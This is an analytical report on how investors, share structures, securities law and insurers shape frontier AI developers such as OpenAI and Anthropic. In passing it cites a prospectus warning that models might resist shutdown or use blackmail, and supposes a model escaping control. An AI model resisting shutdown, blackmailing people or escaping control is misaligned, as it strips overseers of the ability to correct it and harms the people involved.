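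In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had very few formal rights. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them owned equity in OpenAI, which investors valued at over $80 billion. The board at first refused to give way and appointed another interim chief executive. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the board reinstated Altman five days after firing him, under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

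This is strong evidence of leverage because the board refused a specific request from investors and staff, then did what they had asked. In terms of p × L > C, the board stood to lose almost the whole workforce, and Microsoft's job offer made that threat believable. Investors alone might not have succeeded, since much of the threat came from employees.

It is less clear that the pressure worked against safety. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it and did not publicly cite a dispute over safety. Still, the investors and staff defeated the one body that could remove the chief executive without regard to profit. Six months later Jan Leike, who had led some of OpenAI's safety work, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint does not show that Altman's reinstatement caused this, since it may have started earlier.

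### Money that depended on a restructuring

OpenAI originally limited how much profit its investors could make. In late 2024 it announced plans to give investors ordinary shares and to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

The Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, announced in March 2025, that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. The condition may have sped this up, but OpenAI already wanted the change, and there is no record of it refusing.

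OpenAI's original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and companies in those states. The final terms gave investors shares with no cap on profits and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the business.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Main rights in the published terms |
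|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints and can remove the directors of the business; its safety committee can hold back a release |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Use of OpenAI's models and products until 2032; OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services |
| Staff and other investors | About 47% | Mainly a share of the company's value |

Later funding has diluted these stakes. Microsoft's published rights were commercial and did not include a board seat or a direct vote on whether OpenAI should release a model, though OpenAI would probably listen to a company that supplies so much of its computing.

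Investors could still weaken OpenAI's foundation. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors could push OpenAI toward this without openly demanding it, simply by offering a low price for its shares.

They have already affected the timing of the listing. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?*, relaying a New York Times report from June, says bankers gave OpenAI a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to aim for $1 trillion. Altman called the lower valuation a "nonstarter". In September he gave a different reason for waiting, which was the work needed on safety and alignment (how reliably AI systems do what people intend). Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026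 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* quotes him as saying it was unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade".

Both reasons may be sincere, but the valuation problem came first and could explain the delay on its own, so the postponement doesn't show that investors made OpenAI more careful. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027".

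### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's November offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, about 956 million of them new. The buyers got Class A shares, one of five classes with different financial and voting rights. The table draws on the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and on reports of its later versions.

| Class | Who holds it | Share of general votes | Special power |
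|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, founders and staff | 49.9% together | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None | Becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |

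Only Classes A and N entitle their holders to a share of the company's value.

The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the total votes, however many Class A shares are sold. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, so four are normally enough to decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that examined the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders.

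The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the share 450 days later without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. But they could not replace all of those directors at once, because the board would move to staggered three-year terms, KSL reported.

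Anthropic created the trust in 2023 as a separate body, intended to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust gained its board seats in stages. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to a forum comment by Kingston, a business ethics professor. The trust does not run the company. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", though the directors it elects presumably could.

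Investors used to have more power over the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written when little about the arrangement was public, argued that stockholders could overrule or abolish it. A June 2026 Fortune article confirms that a supermajority of investors could end it. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' limited votes may therefore matter more than they seem to, and staff who care about safety have a say that public shareholders lack.

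### What would happen to a safety resolution

Suppose an investor who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares in the offering files a resolution in November 2027, as soon as Rule 14a-8 allows. Like the earlier draft for Alphabet, the resolution asks the board to report on who can delay a model's release, and Anthropic puts it on the ballot.

The founders would then decide the result. They also own Class A shares, about 1.7 billion between them on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some options and shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes for other people. At the offer price the company's $1.1 trillion value implies about 13 billion shares in all. Amazon and Google hold 28.4% of these without votes, which leaves roughly 9.5 billion that can vote. The founders' part of that is

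1.7 / 9.5 ≈ 18%

of the Class A votes, or about 9% of all votes. Together with their 50.1%, they have around 59%, and everyone else has 41%.

If the founders opposed the resolution, it would lose even if every other shareholder supported it. To file it again, the investor would need about 12% of the outside votes the first time, 37% the second time and 61% after that. These thresholds are higher than the 10%, 30% and 50% given earlier for Anthropic, which counted only the founders' joint share.

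The resolution could pass without a majority of the founders in one case, if three supported it, three opposed it and one did not vote. The Class F votes would then generally follow the Class A votes, so a resolution with 60% of the Class A votes would win 60% of the overall vote. Such a tie would probably need a public split among people who have worked together for years.

Even then, the board could ignore the advisory vote. The investor could not remove the directors, because the trust chooses four of them and the founders' votes decide the other three. She might do better to send her request to the trustees, who can replace a majority of the board, and to the board's safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, that committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A resolution with strong outside support would help her case with both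 the trustees and the committee.

### Disclosure, lawsuits and the share price

Listing on a stock exchange gives outsiders more information. Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned that its models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

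Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves, since a buyer cannot easily complain about a danger the company described. But under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated or left out something important, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who have a defence if they checked the facts properly. This gives the banks a reason to question a developer's safety claims before selling the shares.

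Suppose Anthropic had reported passing a safety test that it had in fact failed, and that its shares fell to $60 when the truth came out (this is invented). The buyers' losses would come to as much as

980 million × ($83 − $60) ≈ $22.5 billion,

less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Against such a sum, the cost of reporting test results honestly is tiny.

In practice, fewer people could sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023, in a case about the software company Slack, that buyers must show their shares came from the registered offering. Most of Anthropic's earlier shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, but The Tech Portal reported that they could sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner, some from the first day. Someone who bought on the exchange would struggle to prove that her shares came from the offering and not from an earlier shareholder.

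For later statements, shareholders can use a broader anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, but must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In 2018, for example, Alphabet found a fault that had exposed private data on its Google+ social network, but did not mention it in its next reports to investors. Shareholders sued, arguing among other things that Alphabet had presented such problems as mere possibilities. An appeals court allowed much of the case to go ahead, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million. A developer that warned investors its models "could" escape control when one already had would run a similar risk.

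Vague promises are harder to enforce because courts often dismiss statements like Amodei's listing-day safety pledge as too general for investors to rely on. A campaigner who wants a promise with legal weight would do better to press for specific facts, such as which models outsiders tested and when.

The larger weakness is that securities law penalises false statements rather than dangerous conduct, so Anthropic could take a risk and still comply if it had described that risk accurately.

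A falling share price could hurt the company more directly, by reducing the value of employees' shares and making it more expensive to raise the money Anthropic will need for its computing commitments. Investors did not seem worried at first. The day before trading began, about 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless, The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reported. The shares opened 34% above the offer price. Investors may have thought the criticism was wrong, or right but unlikely to affect profits.

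An accident would be a better test. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, so its shareholders have a financial interest in OpenAI's and Google's safety too. Companies can also incur costs years after shareholders first complain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted resolutions on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

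### Is it good that shareholders cannot outvote the founders?

Anthropic tells investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities even if its shares suffer, NDTV Profit reported. In an ordinary company, shareholders could vote out the directors responsible or sell control to a bidder who promised to reverse the decision. Insulating the board from shareholders prevents both. The argument for insulation is serious because in 2023 OpenAI's investors overcame a board that had the formal right to ignore them.

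Limiting investors' control has not obviously made capital harder to raise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, but demand for Anthropic's shares was strong.

The case against insulating Anthropic from its shareholders is that this works equally well against shareholders who want more caution. For example, people who bought shares in November cannot vote to stop the company automating its AI research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The founders also have a stake in the share price. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price, though they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

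Some critics think that Anthropic has already given way to its investors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company loosened its safety policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and the rating group SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion, it removed its commitment to pause. The timing is weak evidence of investor influence, because Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout and almost any policy change would have coincided with a higher valuation. There is also no record of an investor asking for these changes, and founders competing with OpenAI could have made them without being asked.

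The disagreement depends on whether the founders are more cautious than the shareholders who would otherwise outvote them. At present they probably are, since the 2026 AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would have failed even without the founders' votes. The shareholders that Anthropic's structure shuts out are therefore mostly people who want profits. After a serious accident, those shareholders could become more cautious while the founders might want to press on.

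Shareholders have one right against the founders that investors in ordinary companies lack. Delaware law lets holders of at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund or a group of wealthy campaigners could easily buy. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

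### Investors who sell to the company

Formal rights also matter less when the investor has other leverage over the company. Shortly after OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. The trust's shares would not prevent employees from leaving or a cloud supplier from offering them jobs.

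Several of Anthropic's investors, including Amazon and Google, also supply it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which together bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the listing, all make or design chips or rent out computing. When Anthropic grows, they gain from both its orders and the rising value of their shares. AllMind reports that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic holding by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

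Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, so Anthropic could mistrust Google's safety requests, as it might SpaceX's. SpaceX, a rival supplier without this kind of stake, has become more important since it first rented computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

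These companies could still ask for changes that do not reduce their sales, such as stronger protection against theft of the models stored in their data centres. They have good reason to, since a theft could expose their own systems and lower the value of their shares. Holders of Class N shares cannot vote for this protection, but they can write it into the next computing contract.

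## Pricing AI liability and deciding what to exclude

Insurers influence developers by deciding, usually once a year, whether to cover their risks, at what price and with which exclusions. Underwriters, who make these decisions, see far more businesses that use AI than companies that build it.

Suppose a chain of home improvement shops runs a customer chatbot on a frontier developer's model and wants liability insurance. The underwriter first asks who could sue the chain and for what, then estimates how often that might happen and how much each claim would cost. She also has to check whether her other customers could claim at the same time. She needs these answers before she can set a limit, a premium and a deductible (the part of each loss the customer pays), or exclude the risk.

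### Which policy would pay

Companies usually buy several liability policies, each for a different kind of claim. Two law-firm guides, Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) and Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, match common AI claims to the policies that might cover them.

| Claim | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|
| A product that uses AI injures someone | General or product liability |
| A hiring tool discriminates against applicants | Employment practices liability |
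| Shareholders say the company exaggerated what its AI can do | Directors' and officers' liability |
| Software sold to a client makes costly errors | Technology errors and omissions |
| Staff put customers' private data into an outside chatbot | Cyber or professional liability |

Insurance cover usually depends on what the claimant alleges rather than the technology involved, so one chatbot can lead to claims under several policies. Some claims fit none of them well. In *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Andrews quotes Thomas Bentz, a lawyer who asks whether general liability or cyber insurance should pay when an AI program injures somebody.

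Many policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The underwriter may therefore already be covering the chain's chatbot under a policy priced before the chatbot existed.

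### Estimating the cost

The expected cost of a risk is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. If the chain has a 1% chance each year of having to pay a customer $1 million, the expected cost is $10,000 a year.

Estimating the 1% is hard because AI claims have a short history and are rising fast, whereas a car insurer can look at decades of accidents. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in 2025 alone. An underwriter who relied on the 2024 count would have expected fewer than half of the lawsuits filed in 2025. The count also covers AI-related lawsuits of every kind, including patent disputes, so it is a poor guide to how often a shop's chatbot will injure someone.

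The claims vary just as much in size. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, which probably cost it very little. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, whose AI search summaries falsely described it as the target of a state lawsuit.

Without a long record, underwriters rely on what they can observe about the customer. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, a British start-up that sells AI liability cover, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour. Testudo asks which company supplies the model, what the customer uses it for and what business the customer is in, and it scans US court records to see where lawsuits are coming from. Other underwriters look at whether a company trains its staff to recognise AI fraud or has a person check what the AI sends to clients. Panos Leledakis,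 an insurance industry trainer, told Andrews that such questions were not yet standard or decisive.

### When one fault reaches every customer

Suppose the underwriter insures a thousand businesses like the chain, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. She should expect ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the total will stay fairly close to that. Even the worst year in 200 would bring only about 19 claims.

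If all thousand firms use the same model and their losses come only from a fault in it, each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss each year, and the expected total is still $10 million a year. But all the firms claim in the same year, on average once in 100 years, for a total of $1 billion. Insurers call this a correlated loss.

The one-in-200 year matters because European Union rules use it as the yardstick for how much capital an insurer must hold. Premiums can cover the expected claims, but the insurer's shareholders have to stand behind the rest, and they want a return for doing so. Leaving out running costs, a simple price is

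premium = E + r × (T − E)

where E is the expected total, T is the one-in-200-year total and r is the return that shareholders want. The table takes r as 10%.

| Illustration: 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion |
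| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Total premium | $10.9 million | $109 million |
| Premium for each firm | $10,900 | $109,000 |

A firm would be unlikely to pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. It would do better to keep the risk, unless the loss would bankrupt it.

The second column exaggerates the problem for a large insurer. The same capital can also back hurricane or car insurance, because a faulty model is unlikely to cause large losses in the same year as a record storm. The extra premium could also pay some of the claims. But the one-in-200 yardstick can miss a shared fault. Suppose the fault has only a 0.1% chance each year and the rest of each firm's 1% comes from independent accidents. The one-in-200 total is then $18 million, slightly less than with no shared fault, so the formula gives a slightly lower price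 even though the insurer could still lose $1 billion.

Nobody knows how closely losses from AI would be linked across businesses. Many businesses rely on models from a few developers, but their losses also depend on how they use those models, and a single fault would not hurt them all equally. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

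An insurer can deal with this by covering ordinary accidents and excluding the shared fault. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Chubb has done something similar, covering some AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at once. Its customers can then buy cover at roughly the price in the first column, but they are uninsured if many of them suffer the same loss together.

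Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. In the shared-fault example, if the government paid everything above $100 million, the insurer would need $99 million of capital beyond its expected claims, and each firm's premium would fall to $10,900, the same as for independent losses. If the fault occurred, taxpayers would pay the other $900 million, an expected cost of $9 million a year.

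### The standard exclusions

Insurers can exclude AI risks they do not want to cover. Many US insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Since January 2026, ISO has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

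| Form | What it removes | A claim that the chain would have to pay itself |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer follows the chatbot's advice on wiring a lamp and is burned |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The chatbot falsely calls a rival a fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and finished work | A shelf that the chain designed with AI and fitted falls on someone |

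Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, invasion of privacy and some copyright claims. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition clearly includes the chain's chatbot. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the definition in full.

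The exclusions apply to claims "arising out of" generative AI, which could cover very loose connections. A builder might use AI only for one estimate, but the exclusion could still apply if that estimate contributed to a later accident, a researcher told Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley wrote what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. It excludes coverage for claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Berkley defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions or decisions, which seems to include an email spam filter. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, says exclusions of this kind can also apply to claims over a company's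 statements about its AI or its failure to supervise it.

*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on the policyholder-side law blog Policyholder Pulse, argues that courts probably won't enforce AI exclusions literally. US courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and they often refuse to read one so broadly that it leaves the policyholder with almost no cover. If a lawsuit mixes AI claims with others, the insurer generally has to defend all of it. Some older policies cover injuries that happened while they were in force, even if the lawsuit comes years later, so a company could still claim under a policy from 2023. No leading case had tested AI exclusions by July 2026.

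### How far insurers have used them

Most insurers must file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI losses from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, PYMNTS reports, citing The Information. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. AIG, Great American and Berkley made similar requests, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

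Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. It found at least one in every state except Minnesota. Each record covers one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 30 states presumably appears 30 times. The count leaves out specialist insurers that do not need state approval for their wording, some of which had exclusions before ISO did.

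Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal listed AIG and Chubb among the insurers that could choose to use the ISO forms in future, and an AIG spokesman said only that the company adopts such standard forms automatically. Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt these forms immediately, though he sells the cover that companies would then need. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still called the rollout limited and advised companies to worry more about older exclusions that insurers could apply to AI claims, such as those for data breaches or professional services.

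Competition may be discouraging insurers from excluding AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October to call AI exclusions a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. But Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. Small firms have less choice because they rarely have a broker powerful enough to bargain for them.

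### Insurance written for AI

A company that loses its silent cover can buy affirmative cover, a policy that names AI failures as insured losses. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (insurers of other insurers), sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million. Armilla, Testudo and several other start-ups also sell AI cover. PYMNTS reports that limits in this market range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

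Testudo designed its policy to fill the gap left by the ISO exclusions. It covers injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement, the disclosure of private data, and financial losses that AI errors cause to others. The home improvement chain could use it to cover the burned customer's claim. The builder may have more trouble getting insured, because Trades Coverage found no state-approved standalone policy for contractors that replaces what the exclusions remove.

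Affirmative policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a model that the customer has named, and only for its stated purpose. The customer might lose cover when the developer replaces the model with a new version. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, a description that fits any large language model. The insurer QBE agreed to cover fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, so a $10 million policy would pay at most $250,000 toward them.

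### The developers' own cover

Frontier developers have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, but little insurance on the scale of the claims they face. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, with Aon's help, had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another source put the amount much lower, but the sources agreed it was far too little for the lawsuits OpenAI faced.

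In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to authors who had accused it of using about half a million pirated books to train its models. The settlement was at least five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover and 30 times Munich Re's largest policy. Anthropic used its own money to help pay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Even a larger policy might have excluded the claim as deliberate wrongdoing.

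OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money to pay claims. The money would come from the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. A company can do this more formally through a captive, an insurer it owns that mainly covers its own risks. Neither arrangement transfers the risk outside the company, so OpenAI's shareholders would bear the cost if it lost the lawsuits.

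The gap had not closed a year later. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers' potential liabilities ran into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in a high estimate, but Anthropic's own share prospectus also warns that after a catastrophe even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Lewin-Smith said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". When Testudo launched, it did not insure developers, because it thought developers' technology errors and omissions policies already covered them.

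Losing existing cover would probably not hurt a developer much. Suppose an insurer threatens to withdraw a $300 million policy, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will need the whole amount. Losing the policy would cost the developer about $15 million a year on average, less the premium it would no longer pay. Anthropic could have paid the entire copyright settlement with just over 1% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September 2026. A policy is worth somewhat more to a developer if investors and regulators take it as a sign that an outsider has examined the risk, which is one reason insurers give for selling such small policies.

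### Who pays under the developers' contracts

Developers also limit their liability in their contracts with business customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap what either side can recover at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude compensation for lost profits and make the customer responsible for checking whether the model's answers suit its purpose. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar 12-month limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

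Suppose the home improvement chain pays Anthropic $60,000 a year, and a court orders it to pay $1 million to the customer who was burned. The chain can recover at most $60,000 from Anthropic, and possibly nothing. If its insurer has attached CG 40 47, the chain has to pay at least $940,000 itself.

An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but here the cap would apply to the insurer too. If one faulty model cost a thousand such firms $1 billion in total, the developer would owe them no more than $60 million. Underwriters cannot expect to recover much from the developer, so they have good reason to exclude the risk from the firms' policies. If they do, the firms that use AI pay for most of the harm.

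Copyright liability, by contrast, stays mostly with the developers, and copyright has produced the largest known settlement. If someone sues a paying customer, claiming that Anthropic's model or its output infringes their copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, with no 12-month limit. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make a similar promise to businesses that build on its models. The promises have exceptions. Anthropic's, for example, does not cover infringement caused by the customer's changes to the text.

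The caps do not bind people who never agreed to them. The burned customer could sue the developer as well as the chain, just as families have sued OpenAI over suicides they say ChatGPT encouraged. AI developers may also lack the protection that US law has given websites since 1996 against liability for what their users post, because a model helps to create the content. OpenAI's 2025 agreement passes some of this risk back to business customers. If a claim against OpenAI is related to an application that a business customer built, that customer must pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs, and the 12-month limit does not apply. The chain could therefore have to pay for both lawsuits. Anthropic asks for less, mainly compensation for claims about data the customer supplied or use that broke Anthropic's rules.

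These are standard terms, and large customers can ask for better ones. A customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year already has a high cap, because the cap rises with its fees, and it can threaten to switch to a competitor. The chain has no such leverage, even though its chatbot could injure someone just as badly.

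## Using insurance to change how developers manage risk

An insurer keeps whatever part of the premium it does not pay out in claims, so it has a reason to make its customers safer. The table shows several ways insurers in other industries have done this, with examples from Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). The last column is hypothetical. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

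| Method | Where insurers have used it | A version for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse customers who lack a safeguard | Cyber insurance | No cover unless outsiders test a model before release |
| Inspect, and charge less for safer practice | Nuclear power plants | A lower premium for better protection against model theft |
| Write safety standards | Electrical goods, from 1894 | Rules for containing AI agents during tests |
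| Pool data on claims | Medical malpractice | A shared record of accidents and near misses |
| Press for laws | Airbags in cars | Compulsory reporting of serious incidents |

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's demands reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

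Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two American law professors, think insurers can often change how their customers manage risk. In an article condensed for the Cato Institute, they argue that government regulators do not usually know more than insurers and have less to gain from getting a rule right. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, and may lose customers to a competitor that judges it better. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a supporting example: American building owners follow fire codes mainly because they cannot get fire insurance otherwise. Allen worries that insurers are now excluding AI losses without offering cover to companies that take precautions, so insurance gives companies no reason to take them.

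Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think that competition often discourages insurers from improving safety. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million finding out which safeguards stop AI agents from deleting customers' files. Its customers adopt the safeguards, and their expected claims fall by $5 million a year. Because these customers now cost less to insure, a rival that spent nothing on the research can offer them a lower price, and the first insurer may never recover its $2 million.

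Liability insurers can also save money without preventing any harm. They pay when a customer loses a lawsuit, so they may advise customers to fill in checklists or keep damaging information out of writing. But Trout notes that Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find. It has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, so no rival can take its customers after it has made them safer.

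### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest recent comparison. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s and took about 20 years to turn it into a standard product. They helped to spread multi-factor authentication, in which users confirm a login with something besides a password, such as a code sent to their phone, and Tech Policy Press gives them much of the credit for making it common. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have done this much earlier.

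Competition on price explains the delay. Suppose an insurer offers a company a policy for $50,000 a year if it installs multi-factor authentication, and a rival offers the same cover for $40,000 with no conditions. The company loses nothing by refusing the first insurer's request, so L is zero in p × L > C and the request fails however cheap the safeguard is. After heavy losses, insurers raise their prices and become more selective, and customers can no longer avoid the condition by switching.

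That happened around 2020 and 2021, when claims surged because of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Trout and colleagues argue that earlier security requirements could have reduced the surge. In his 2025 article, Trout blamed it mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic, which few insurers had foreseen. Both explanations could be right, since the pandemic may have increased attacks while weak security let more of them succeed.

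Cyber insurers did fairly well overall. The WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. This percentage, the loss ratio, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to earlier levels.

A low loss ratio does not show that insurance made anyone safer, because the ratio also falls when insurers raise prices or exclude more losses. Comparing attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones would give better evidence, as would counting successful attacks before and after an insurer imposed a requirement. Insurance also covers too little of the damage to have a large effect on every company. Trout and colleagues report that companies with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach, and that insurance covers between 1%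 and 10% of all cyber losses.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the history of cyber insurance to argue against relying on insurers for AI safety. According to CSIS, their research found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped criminals pay for further attacks.

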